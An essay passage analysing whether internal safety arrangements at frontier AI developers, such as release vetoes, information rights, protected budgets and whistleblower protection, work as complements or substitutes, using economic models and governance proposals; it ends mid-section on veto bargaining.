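# Complementarity among organizational safety levers at frontier AI developers

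## What safety levers are, and what makes two of them complements

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their managers decide when to train a new model, whether staff may use it before its release, and when to offer it to the public. A careless decision can put a dangerous model into use, but caution can mean losing months of revenue and a lead over competitors. Managers usually feel the lost revenue sooner than the danger. One remedy is a safety lever, a formal arrangement inside the company meant to make unsafe decisions less likely.

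The most obvious lever is the veto, the right to stop or delay a training run, an internal use or a release. A protected budget gives safety staff money, people and computing power that the managers they oversee cannot cut. The reporting line determines whom a safety team answers to, and therefore who decides its pay, promotions and dismissals; a line to the board instead of the head of product should shield the team's findings from commercial pressure. Under board oversight, major safety decisions go to the directors, who can question and replace executives. An information right entitles its holder to documents, data or access without the permission of the people under scrutiny. Protection from dismissal lets a safety officer, or any employee with a concern, report bad news without losing their job over it. In an internal audit, staff who took no part in a decision check whether the company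 followed its own rules. Executives' bonuses can depend on safety as well as on launches, so that executives lose less money from a delay.

Any of these levers can be hollow, meaning that it exists on paper but changes no decisions. For example, a committee may hold a veto for years without using it because it never learns of a decision it would block. Such cases suggest that each lever needs the others to work. Another view is that one well-chosen lever can provide much of the benefit on its own, and a third is that whoever controls the company decides whether any set of levers stays effective. Choosing among these views requires defining precisely what it means for one lever to need another, and economists worked out such a definition while studying factories.

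### The interaction between two levers

Two practices are complements if each adds more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each adds less. *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Porter and Siggelkow, 2008) defines the terms this way for business activities, and the same definitions apply to safety levers. A lever's marginal value is what it adds given the levers already in place.

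Let v stand for the percentage of dangerous releases that a company's levers stop, counting only releases that would have gone ahead with neither lever, so that v(neither) is zero. For two levers A and B, the interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

A positive result means that the levers are complements and a negative one that they are substitutes. At zero their effects simply add up.

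An example with invented numbers shows how a veto and an information right can interact. Suppose a safety committee can veto releases but sees only what the product team chooses to show it. It stops only the 2 percent of releases whose dangers are too obvious to hide. The committee has formal authority (the recognized right to decide), but whoever writes its briefing has real authority (effective control over the decision). If the committee can instead read every test result but has no veto, it persuades managers to hold back 10 percent of releases. With both levers it stops 40 percent, and with neither it stops none. The interaction is therefore 40 − 2 − 10 + 0, or 28 percentage points.

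The veto is worth 2 points without the information right and 30 with it. The information right is worth 10 points without the veto and 38 with it. Each lever therefore adds 28 points to the value of the other. These two increases are necessarily equal, so the extra 28 points can't be credited to one lever or the other by arithmetic alone.

Porter and Siggelkow's example of substitutes comes from manufacturing. As a firm invests more in quality control, fewer defective products reach customers, so extra after-sale service for faulty goods becomes less valuable. Safety checks can also be substitutes. Suppose two review teams work independently and each catches half of all dangerous releases. Together they catch 75 percent, because each team finds only half of what the other missed, and the interaction is 75 − 50 − 50 + 0, or −25. On this measure, any two independent checks that each catch some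 dangerous releases are substitutes, because each leaves less for the other to catch.

For two levers to be complements, one has to supply something the other uses, as testing supplies the results that inform a veto. Two independent checks that stopped 2 and 10 percent of dangerous releases on their own would stop 11.8 percent together, far less than the 40 percent in the example.

### Supermodularity, and why complements tend to arrive together

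For more than two levers, or for levers that come in degrees, economists use a broader property called supermodularity. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009), a review of research on complementary practices, explains it in words taken from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts: raising every component together gains more than the sum of the gains from raising each one separately. The formal version, which goes back to work by Donald Topkis in 1978, compares any two packages of levers with two new ones: a package of everything in either, and a package of only what they share. The values of the new packages must add up to at least as much as the values of the original two. The veto and the information right meet this condition because having both is worth 40 and having neither is worth 0, which add up to more than the 2 and 10 they are worth separately.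 Where the condition holds for every pair of packages, a lever's marginal value never falls as other levers are added.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, applied this mathematics to how firms are organized. Manufacturers were then moving from mass production to flexible production of many goods, with new equipment, closer attention to quality and faster responses to the market. Milgrom and Roberts modeled a firm that chooses its most profitable combination of practices, and the model reproduced many of the patterns observers had noticed. In particular, as Porter and Siggelkow point out, the model explained why a firm had to change a wide range of its activities to move successfully from one system to the other. *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) is the chapter on the subject in *The Handbook of Organizational Economics*.

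The method requires neither differentiability nor convexity, which matters for safety levers. The older definition of complements in economics relied on derivatives, which measure the effect of slightly increasing each practice. That makes little sense for a veto, which a committee either has or lacks.

The two-lever example shows why companies tend to adopt complements together. Suppose stopping each percentage point of dangerous releases is worth one unit of money to the company, and the veto costs it 15 units in delays and staff time. The information right costs 30 units at first, but better record-keeping later reduces that to 20.

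| Levers in place | Dangerous releases stopped (%) | Net value when the information right costs 30 | Net value when the information right costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto only | 2 | −13 | −13 |
| Information right only | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Both | 40 | −5 | 5 |

The company does best with neither lever at the higher cost and with both at the lower cost, even though the veto is no cheaper. Porter and Siggelkow give the general result that, in a system of complements, a fall in the cost of any one element raises the best level of each of the others or leaves it unchanged.

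In the same example, a company that starts with neither lever and tries them one at a time loses 13 units on the veto or 10 on the information right. It would reasonably abandon either trial and never reach the combination, which yields a net gain. Ennen and Richter note that under the assumptions of traditional microeconomics, managers can find the best arrangement by making small adjustments and measuring the result after each. When practices are complements, this procedure can leave managers with an arrangement that is better than any small variation on it but not the best overall. Tightly linked practices are hard to reform for the same reason, since changing one calls for changing many of the others.

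An observer still cannot infer complementarity just from seeing two practices together. Companies also adopt practices in bundles because a regulator demands them or because competitors have them, which is one reason statistical tests of complementarity are difficult. The prediction also assumes that the company wants fewer dangerous releases. A company that mainly wants to look careful may well settle for the veto alone.

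The formal definition is also stricter than the everyday idea of practices that "fit together". In Porter and Siggelkow's account, the marginal benefit of one practice must rise with the other, at every level of both and regardless of what else the firm does. Real practices often fail that last condition. In a clothing chain such as the Gap, daily deliveries to stores and daily ordering by stores are complements only if the stores have a system that tracks sales as they happen. A veto and an information right might likewise reinforce each other only if the committee has enough staff to read what it receives. Whether those two levers interact would then depend on a third, a protected budget.

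### Lincoln Electric's piece rates

The standard example of complementary practices is Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc welders that pays its factory workers a piece rate, a fixed sum for each task completed. Many other manufacturers also used piece rates, but according to *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric*, a teaching exercise, they had substantial problems and tended to drop the practice, while Lincoln continued to use it extensively and successfully.

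On its own, a piece rate pays only for quantity, so a worker gains nothing by taking care over quality or helping a colleague. A worker who finds a faster method may also fear that management will respond by cutting the rate. Lincoln's other practices address these problems. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a bonus that the company also pays for dependability, quality, new ideas and cooperation. Managers set it by judgment rather than by formula. Over several decades the average bonus was about as large as a worker's total piece-rate pay, and the bonus pool took about half of the firm's earnings before tax and bonuses. *Managing Human Resources* (Jackson, Schuler and Werner, 2018) dates the plan to 1934, when Lincoln adopted it on trial and the first bonus came to about 25 percent of wages. By 1944 workers also had a pension plan,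 promotion from within and continuous employment. A worker with a secure job has less reason to hide a better method for fear that it will make someone redundant. On this reading, the manufacturers that gave up on piece rates had used them without the other practices that made them work at Lincoln.

This is a plausible reading of one much-studied company, but one company cannot establish it. Lincoln's plants abroad provide somewhat better evidence, because national laws differ on which of its practices an employer may use. *Labor Market Institutions and Global Strategic Adaptation* compares Lincoln's foreign subsidiaries from 1996 to 2006. The company performed significantly better in countries that allowed free use of both piecework and a discretionary bonus. That fits complementarity, but the same gap would appear if each practice simply helped on its own. In countries with less favorable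 labor laws, Lincoln still overcame most of the disadvantage by adapting its practices, so an incomplete version of the system still had considerable value.

Gibbons and Henderson offer a different explanation of why rivals find such practices hard to copy. Without denying that practices complement one another, they stress that many of the important ones rest on relational contracts, informal agreements that each side keeps because breaking them would damage future dealings. Lincoln's bonus rests on such an agreement. When the company first expanded overseas, it lost so much there that the firm as a whole made a loss, while Cleveland earned record profits. Nobody had ever needed to settle whether a fair bonus in Cleveland depended on Cleveland's results or the whole firm's. Lincoln based the bonus on Cleveland's results and borrowed money to pay it.

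Their second case, from Toyota, is closer to a safety lever. An assembly-line worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that alerts a supervisor and may stop the line. Any carmaker can install a cord, but if supervisors punish workers even for pulling it with good reason, workers stop using it and it becomes a hollow lever. The cord's value depends on a shared understanding of which problems justify a stop and what happens to someone who stops the line by mistake.

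Gibbons and Henderson also give a simple condition for when such a promise holds. Let C be what a party earns in each period by keeping its word, D what it earns in the one period when it breaks its word, and P what it earns in every period afterwards, once the other side has stopped cooperating. With r as the interest rate at which the party discounts the future, keeping the promise pays as long as

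r < (C − P) / (D − C).

A larger temptation D makes the right-hand side smaller and the promise harder to keep. At an AI developer, this means an informal promise that nobody will suffer for stopping a release is weakest when the release is worth the most, which may be when a stop matters most. Formal protection from dismissal would then add more to a veto than it seems to in ordinary times. Gibbons and Henderson observe that formal and informal agreements are often complementary.

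### More with others, nothing alone, harm alone

People who say a veto is "useless without information" may mean any of several things. They may mean that the veto and the information right are complements, so the veto adds more when the information right is also present. A stronger claim is that the information right is necessary, so the veto adds nothing without it. The strongest claim is that a veto alone does harm. This could happen if executives relaxed their own checks because a committee held a veto, and the committee saw too little to compensate. The table gives invented figures for each claim, again as percentages of dangerous releases stopped, and adds a fourth case.

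| Case | Veto alone | Information right alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The veto adds more with information | 2 | 10 | 40 | 28 |
| The veto adds nothing alone | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| The veto does harm alone | −5 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Each does harm alone, and the pair gains nothing | −5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |

All four pairs are complements, but they call for different decisions. When the veto adds 2 points alone, a company that can get only the veto should take it if doing so requires little effort. When the veto adds nothing alone, the effort is wasted but no one is worse off. When it does harm alone, the company should wait until it can have both levers. The last pair is not worth having, in whole or in part, even though its interaction is positive.

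Cappelli and Neumark found that last pattern in survey data on American employers, according to Porter and Siggelkow. Job rotation and self-managed teams each lowered labor productivity when used alone, and each worked better alongside the other, but together they made no significant difference. There is also some evidence that a partial set can do harm. Porter and Siggelkow describe a survey of 383 European firms by Whittington and colleagues, in which changing only two out of structures, processes and firm boundaries either failed to improve performance or made it worse.

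Two levers are complements by definition if one adds nothing on its own but adds something alongside the other. The converse does not hold, because complements can also be useful on their own, as in the first row. A lever that does harm on its own need not be a complement either, because a veto that does 5 points of harm with or without an information right has an interaction of zero with that right.

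The claims also need different evidence. Showing that a veto adds nothing alone, or does harm alone, requires comparing companies that have only a veto with companies that have neither lever. Showing complementarity requires data on all four combinations of the two levers, because the interaction has four terms. A finding that companies with both levers are safer than companies with neither would be consistent with each of the first three rows of the table, and also with the levers being substitutes.

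## The case that safety levers work only as a set

Stopping a dangerous release takes several steps. Someone has to detect the danger and report it to a body with the authority to act. That body has to decide against the release, and staff have to carry out the decision. The members who made the decision then have to keep their posts, because their replacements could reverse it. If any step fails, the release goes ahead. Each safety lever strengthens only one or two of these steps, so adding a single lever doesn't fix weaknesses in the others.

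### Five steps in a row

Suppose each step succeeds with a certain probability, independently of the others. The probability of stopping a dangerous release is then the product of the five:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

Suppose stopping a dangerous release takes five steps, and all of them must work. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the company stops 59 percent of dangerous releases. If one step falls to 10 percent while the other four stay at 90, it stops only about 7 percent. The result is the same whichever step is weak, so a committee that almost never refuses a release is as unsafe as almost no testing.

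The table shows what a company gains by raising one step from 50 to 90 percent, depending on the state of the other four.

| Success rate of each of the other four steps (%) | Releases stopped before (%) | Releases stopped after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 32.8 | 59.0 | 26.2 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The same reform adds 26 points in a company that does everything else well, but only 0.3 points in one that does everything else badly. If a company starts with all five steps at 50 percent and tries five such reforms separately, undoing each before the next, the gains add up to 12.5 points, compared with 56 points if it keeps all five.

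Levers that strengthen different steps are always complements in this model. If one lever raises the chance of detection by a, another raises the chance of a firm decision by b, and the chances of success at the other three steps multiply to R, then the interaction between the two levers is a × b × R, which is never negative. A lone lever adds nothing only if some other step never succeeds, but in practice a gain of 0.3 points is so small that a company could easily mistake it for no gain.

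*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models a firm's expected output as proportional to the product of its workers' skills, where a worker's skill is the expected share of a product's full value that survives that worker's task. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather at launch made one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a firm whose other workers rarely make mistakes gains the most from one more careful worker and will pay the most for one, so workers of similar skill end up in the same firms. By the same logic, AI developers that already have good safety levers gain the most from adding another, and a careless developer has little reason to start.

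Kremer assumes that a firm cannot substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Safety work sometimes allows this substitution, since a second testing team can catch part of what another team missed. Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent. At an AI developer, a single cause, such as a rushed launch, can weaken testing, reporting and judgment together. In the extreme case, all five steps succeed or fail together, so steps that each work 50 percent of the time stop 50 percent of dangerous releases, rather than the 3 percent they would stop if they failed independently. But raising one step to 90 percent then gains nothing, because the other four still fail in the extra cases where it succeeds. Shared causes of failure therefore make the whole chain more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests, but they make single reforms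 less useful.

### Authority without information

A committee that can veto releases but has no staff to test models fails at detection, because it can't find out which releases are dangerous. A board that sees only what managers send it fails at reporting. Testers may have found the danger, but if managers leave it out of their summary, the directors won't learn of it, and hiring more testers would not help.

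*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements as of October 2024. The board could overrule the company's leaders, but it relied on two internal groups to learn that something was wrong. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass cases on to the leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board, and the company's safety framework did not protect them from removal.

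Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out what happens to authority when information is this uneven. In their model a principal, such as a board, has the formal right to choose among several projects, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates and recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project it likes best. An uninformed one accepts whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

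E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the value to the principal of its favorite project, and α is the fraction of B that it can expect from the agent's favorite.

Suppose a safety committee is informed about 10 percent of release plans and managers about 90 percent. The committee decides for itself in 10 percent of cases, approves the managers' plan in 81 percent and receives no plan in the other 9 percent. It has formal authority over every release but real authority over only a tenth of them. This does little damage if α is close to 1, so that managers want nearly what the committee wants. If α is low, the committee loses most of what it could have achieved. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons a principal stays uninformed, and both are common before a product launch. They remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have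 to approve it.

Another result from the model explains why a veto may need an information right in particular. Managers often know things that would make the committee's own investigation easier. Let β be the fraction of their best outcome that managers can expect when the committee chooses for itself. They volunteer what they know only if β is greater than e. With β at 0.3 and e at 0.9, they keep quiet, because an informed committee would give them 30 percent of what they want, while an uninformed one lets them have their way 90 percent of the time. If the managers held the formal authority themselves, they could only gain from a well-informed committee's advice. So where interests differ sharply, giving an advisory committee a veto can stop managers from volunteering information they used to share.

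An uninformed veto holder can sometimes have power, however. The committee in the model gives in because it would rather accept the managers' plan than have no project. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider projects that would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. If managers can prove that their plan isn't one of these, the principal can withhold approval until they do. A safety committee could use its veto to force disclosure in the same way, by refusing every release until it had seen the test results. This is probably the best reply to the claim that a veto is ineffective without an information right. But the veto would force disclosure only if someone had run the tests, the committee could verify the results, and its members could keep refusing without losing their posts. Testing staff and protection from dismissal would therefore still matter, even if a separate information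 right mattered less.

### Authority without independence

A veto fails at the point of decision if its holder reports to the head of product. The holder may have every test result and an undisputed right to stop the release, but the head of product, whose launch would suffer, sets the holder's pay and promotion and can appoint someone more agreeable before the next release. This can influence the holder without anyone making a threat. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel Prize lecture, describes how strongly employees respond to the wish to impress their superiors. These career incentives can make bonuses unnecessary, but they can also become so strong that people tell their superiors what they want to hear.

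A reporting channel fails without protection from dismissal, because an engineer who has seen an alarming result knows where to send it but has good reason not to. Protection also needs a channel, since otherwise the engineer can speak safely but may not reach anyone able to act.

Pay can undermine a safety lever in a similar way. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who divide their attention between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. The paper shows that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

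The simplest case is an employee who cares only about the total amount of attention the job takes, and so gives all of it to whichever task pays more. Suppose a manager's bonus is worth 10 for each unit of attention spent on launches and 4 for each unit spent on safety. The manager spends no time on safety, and raising the safety bonus to 8 changes nothing. The manager becomes willing to divide attention as the company wishes only when the two bonuses are equal, which the company can achieve by raising the safety bonus to 10 or cutting the launch bonus to 4. Cutting the launch bonus may well be better, because measures of safety are noisy and a large bonus based on them would depend heavily on luck. If the company can't measure safety at all but can't do without it, the best bonus for either task is zero.

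A safety bonus may therefore achieve nothing until the company also changes what it pays for launches. Holmström concludes that a firm designing incentives for one task should consider all of the employee's tasks together. He thinks this kind of imbalance probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration was easy to measure. Strict compliance with every safety rule was much harder to monitor, and a slight delay in repairing a faulty backup system could seem to carry little risk.

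*The Firm as an Incentive System* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1994) extended the argument from bonuses to other ways of motivating workers. It proposed that strong performance pay, ownership of assets and freedom from direct control are complements, and applied this to sales forces. Holmström recounts that earlier studies of the electronics industry had found two arrangements. Independent sales representatives lived entirely on commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products, while sales employees received a fixed wage and could not. A mixture would work badly, because someone paid a fixed wage by one manufacturer and a commission by another would have a strong incentive to neglect the first. By analogy, a safety tester with a fixed salary should also be free of launch targets and outside the launch team's chain of command.

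But under this theory, some levers can be substitutes rather than complements. If strong incentives work better when employees have more freedom, then incentives and controls are substitutes, and the 1991 paper describes constraints on employees as substitutes for performance pay. An AI developer that forbids releasing a model until it passes a fixed set of tests may have less need to pay its managers for caution. A designer still has to consider the levers together, but it may be better to leave one out.

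### How a lever can do harm on its own

The five-step model cannot show that partial reform is dangerous, because raising one step's success rate never lowers the product of all five. The worst a lone lever can do in the model is waste money. A lever does harm only if it weakens another step or protection. In Aghion and Tirole's model, for example, managers share less information once a committee can overrule them.

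A lever can also reduce safety through false assurance, when people relax their own precautions because they assume that it works. Suppose executives catch 20 percent of dangerous releases through their own checks. The company then creates a committee that can veto releases but has little information, so it catches only 5 percent of the dangerous releases that reach it. If the executives stay as careful as before, the company now stops 24 percent. If they relax and catch only 10 percent, it stops 14.5 percent and is less safe than it was without the committee. If the committee had enough information to catch 40 percent, the company would stop 46 percent even with the relaxed executives.

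The harm in this example assumes that the executives' own checks caught some problems, that the executives relax by more than the committee makes up for, and that they don't notice how little the committee catches. With these numbers, the company ends up worse off only if the executives' own catch rate falls below about 16 percent. Outsiders may also relax, as when a regulator inspects a company less because it has a safety committee. All of this is plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't show that people behave this way.

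A more general warning against partial reform comes from the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Under ideal conditions, an economy is efficient when every market meets certain requirements. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one market cannot meet its requirement, making the others meet theirs may reduce welfare. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that consumers value equally. The government taxes two of them and cannot remove the tax on the first, which is 10 percent. Abolishing the second tax would make that market meet its requirement, but it would lower welfare if that tax was anywhere up to 9.6 percent. The second tax kept the prices of the two goods roughly right relative to each other. Without it, people buy too little of the good that is still taxed and too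 much of the other.

The theorem of second best is a mathematical result about optimization, so it can apply outside economics. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, notes that political philosophers already use it to discuss institutional design. For AI developers, it would mean that if the ideal company has ten safety levers and a real company cannot have the tenth, having all of the other nine may not be its best option.

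The second-best theorem shows only that a partial step toward an ideal may do harm, which is less than people sometimes take from it. Wiens stresses that it holds only under specific conditions, and that some obstacles to reaching an ideal do not raise this worry. Lipsey insists that the effect of any one change depends on its context. He rejects both the advice to adopt ideal rules wherever possible and a general presumption in favor of leaving things alone. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue against a lone veto therefore still has to say what the veto would make worse.

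The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the worry disappears if the features in question are valuable in themselves and having more of each is always better. In that case, the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Safety levers don't automatically meet these conditions, because their value lies in the releases they stop. Adding a lever from the ideal set could still make a company less safe if it also made people less careful.

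Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their 1991 results as variations on the theme of the second best. They cite Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, who showed that a contract that specifies price but not quality can be worse than no contract, because it reduces the supplier's incentive to provide quality. A rule that fixed the number of safety tests before a release could have a similar effect if managers responded by choosing easier tests.

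### Rules that require several levers at once

Several rule-makers already require sets of levers. In the United States, a company convicted of a crime can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), section 8B2.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, requires such a company to exercise due diligence in preventing and detecting crimes and to promote a culture of obeying the law. The company must also give the people who run the program day to day adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. The Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) introduced the section, partly in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals.

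A 2010 amendment made the lower fines available to more companies. An article published by the Federalist Society, an American legal organization, explained at the time that a company could now get credit for its compliance program even if senior staff had taken part in the crime, but only if it met several conditions. One was that compliance staff report directly to the board. A company that met all but one of the conditions got no credit, just as a process fails if one of its required steps always fails.

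In its 2015 principles on corporate governance, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, similarly calls for a chief risk officer with sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board. Any dismissal of the officer should require the approval of the board or its risk committee.

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, explains that under the code, companies must give risk management teams appropriate resources, keep them independent, and reward them for estimating risk correctly. Staff must be able to challenge decisions about risk and report concerns, and companies must not retaliate against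 those who take evidence of serious risks to the authorities. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, documentation, staff and computing power, and the code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release to test the model.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, combines a reporting channel with protection from dismissal. Large developers must let risk management staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company, and must tell them each month how the company has responded. The law also forbids developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting such dangers to the authorities or their superiors.

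Rule-makers have their own reason to write lists, because a reluctant company can weaken whatever the rule leaves out. If a law held four of the five steps at 90 percent and managers let the other fall to 10 percent, the company would comply with the law but stop only 7 percent of dangerous releases. But the lists are weak evidence that the levers are complements, because a legislator who thought each lever helped a little on its own would write the same list.

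Recent proposals for oversight within AI companies also combine levers. Caputo's proposal is modeled on independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on the securities it owns. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. Caputo would give OpenAI's internal safety groups protection from removal, funding that does not depend on the company's growth, and members whose appointment the board must ratify. The board would in turn support the groups against the chief executive.

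Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend a longer list of protections for outside bodies: irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms with removal only for cause, and published reasons for every decision. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what users may post. The board's record gives some support to the idea that such a body needs binding powers, since it has issued more than 200 decisions that Meta had to follow. It has also made more than 300 recommendations that Meta was free to ignore. By the board's count, Meta adopted about 75 percent of those at least in part, so its nonbinding advice often had an effect, although it came from a body that could also issue orders.

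## The case that a single lever can do much of the work

The argument for combining levers assumes that they do different jobs. When two levers do the same job, the second adds less once the first is in place, and a company that can get only one may lose little. Defenders of single levers also argue that most of the danger often comes from one weak step, that a veto can restrain managers even if nobody uses it, and that adopting some levers leads to adopting others.

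### Two checks on the same danger

Suppose two independent review teams each catch 60 percent of dangerous releases, and either can stop a release by itself. Together they catch 84 percent, so the second team adds only 24 points to the first team's 60. A third such team would add 9.6 points.

These teams work in parallel, meaning that a dangerous release gets through only if both fail. Levers work in series if both must succeed, as in the five-step model. For example, a hotline for worried staff and an internal audit team work in parallel if both report straight to the board and the auditors choose what to inspect. They work in series if the auditors inspect only what the hotline brings them and the board acts only on what the auditors confirm. In series, with the same 60 percent success rates, the pair stops 36 percent of dangerous releases, and either lever alone stops none. For success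 rates p₁ and p₂, the interaction is −p₁p₂ in parallel and p₁p₂ in series, or −36 and +36 points here. Whether the same two levers complement each other therefore depends on who receives the reports and what happens next.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far defense in depth, the engineering term for parallel protection, can work for technical methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. A less reliable method can therefore add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails in different conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the methods share many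 weaknesses, though the overlap varies notably.

Review teams can share blind spots too. Suppose neither team can see 30 percent of dangers, perhaps because both rely on the same tests. If each still catches 60 percent overall, together they catch about 69 percent, instead of the 84 percent they would catch if their misses were independent. The second team then adds 9 points instead of 24. This weakens the case for a second team of the same kind, but the first team alone still misses 40 percent of dangers, and a different kind of check could catch much of that.

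Extra checks can make a system less safe. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gives three reasons why more guards might make nuclear sites less secure: one event can disable several protections at once, guards can leave the work to one another, and people who feel well protected can take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In the example of the two review teams, if each relies on the other so much that its own catch rate drops below 37 percent, the two together catch less than one careful team would alone.

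A similar argument in corporate governance research is the substitution hypothesis, that a board has less need of outside directors if a large shareholder already watches the managers. Rediker and Seth (1995), in *Boards of directors and substitution effects of alternative governance mechanisms*, tested the idea on 81 American bank holding companies. They examined how monitoring by outside directors varied with monitoring by large outside shareholders, inside directors' monitoring of one another, and managers' share ownership, and found results consistent with substitution. Arthur and Taylor (1995), in *Takeover Markets and Corporate Board Composition*, found that companies in states with more restrictive takeover laws had a higher proportion of outside directors, as would be expected if those directors made up for a weaker threat of takeover.

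But both findings concern which mechanisms companies have, not how well those mechanisms work. A large shareholder may keep outside directors off the board to protect its own influence, whether or not they would have added anything. The original result also depends on the method used. *Revisiting Substitution Effects of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* repeated Rediker and Seth's study on a large sample from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and reproduced almost all of their findings, but these disappeared once the replication accounted for what shapes a company's governance choices or tested for substitution differently.

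People who think levers need each other can accept the parallel model, because it describes only one step, detection. If a committee refuses a tenth of the releases that reviewers flag, increasing detection from 60 to 84 percent raises the share of dangerous releases stopped from 6 to 8.4 percent.

### The weakest step

The five-step model also provides the best argument for a single reform. If one step works 10 percent of the time and the others work 90 percent of the time, raising the weak step to 90 percent increases the share of dangerous releases stopped from about 7 percent to 59 percent. Making any one of the other steps perfect instead increases that share by less than one percentage point.

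Development economists call such a weak point a binding constraint. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argue that poor countries should look for theirs instead of working through a long list of reforms, since governments have limited political and administrative capacity. They start from distortions, such as taxes, that separate what an activity is worth to society from what it is worth to the people who carry it out. If τⱼ is the size of the distortion in activity j, then increasing it slightly changes welfare u by

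du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ × ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ,

where sᵢ and pᵢ are the social and private values of a little more of activity i. The term λⱼ is the direct benefit of reducing the distortion. The sum captures the effects on other distorted activities, which can add to that benefit or cancel it.

A government that removed every distortion at once could ignore the sum, because every λ would be zero. Hausmann and colleagues call this the "technically correct, but practically impossible strategy". A government could also try to choose reforms with favorable side effects, but those effects are very hard to estimate in advance. The researchers therefore recommend starting where λⱼ is largest, because interactions with other distortions are least likely to outweigh a large direct benefit.

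The largest distortion does not necessarily have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax will do little for growth if nobody wants to invest. Similarly, an AI developer's most obvious flaw might be a tiny testing budget, but more money for tests would achieve little if the release committee never refused a release.

Hausmann and colleagues find the constraint by working backwards from slow growth. They ask whether investment earns low returns, investors cannot keep the returns, or finance is hard to get, and then look for the cause behind the answer. An AI developer could trace its recent warnings in a similar way. If testers found the problem each time but the directors never heard about it, reporting is the place to start. Leipziger and Zagha, writing from inside the World Bank, endorse the method in *Getting Out of the Rut* but admit that it is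 "easier said than done". They also expect the constraint to change over time, so the advice amounts to making one reform after another.

However, a company may have more than one weak step. If two of its five steps each work 10 percent of the time, the other three each work 90 percent of the time, and all five must work to stop a dangerous release, the company stops 0.7 percent of such releases. Raising one weak step to 90 percent increases this to 6.6 percent, and raising both increases it to 59 percent. Several weak steps may well be the usual case, because managers who dislike oversight can underfund the testers, edit the reports and choose the committee.

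Picking the largest λ also does not remove the risk of harm. In one of Hausmann and colleagues' examples, a country has tariffs on both a final good and one of its inputs. Cutting the input tariff makes the final good more profitable to produce, which expands an industry that is already too large. If the distortion in the final good is severe enough, the reform lowers welfare.

### A veto that nobody uses

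A safety committee's veto can change what managers propose even if the committee never uses it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the same logic for the American president's veto over legislation.

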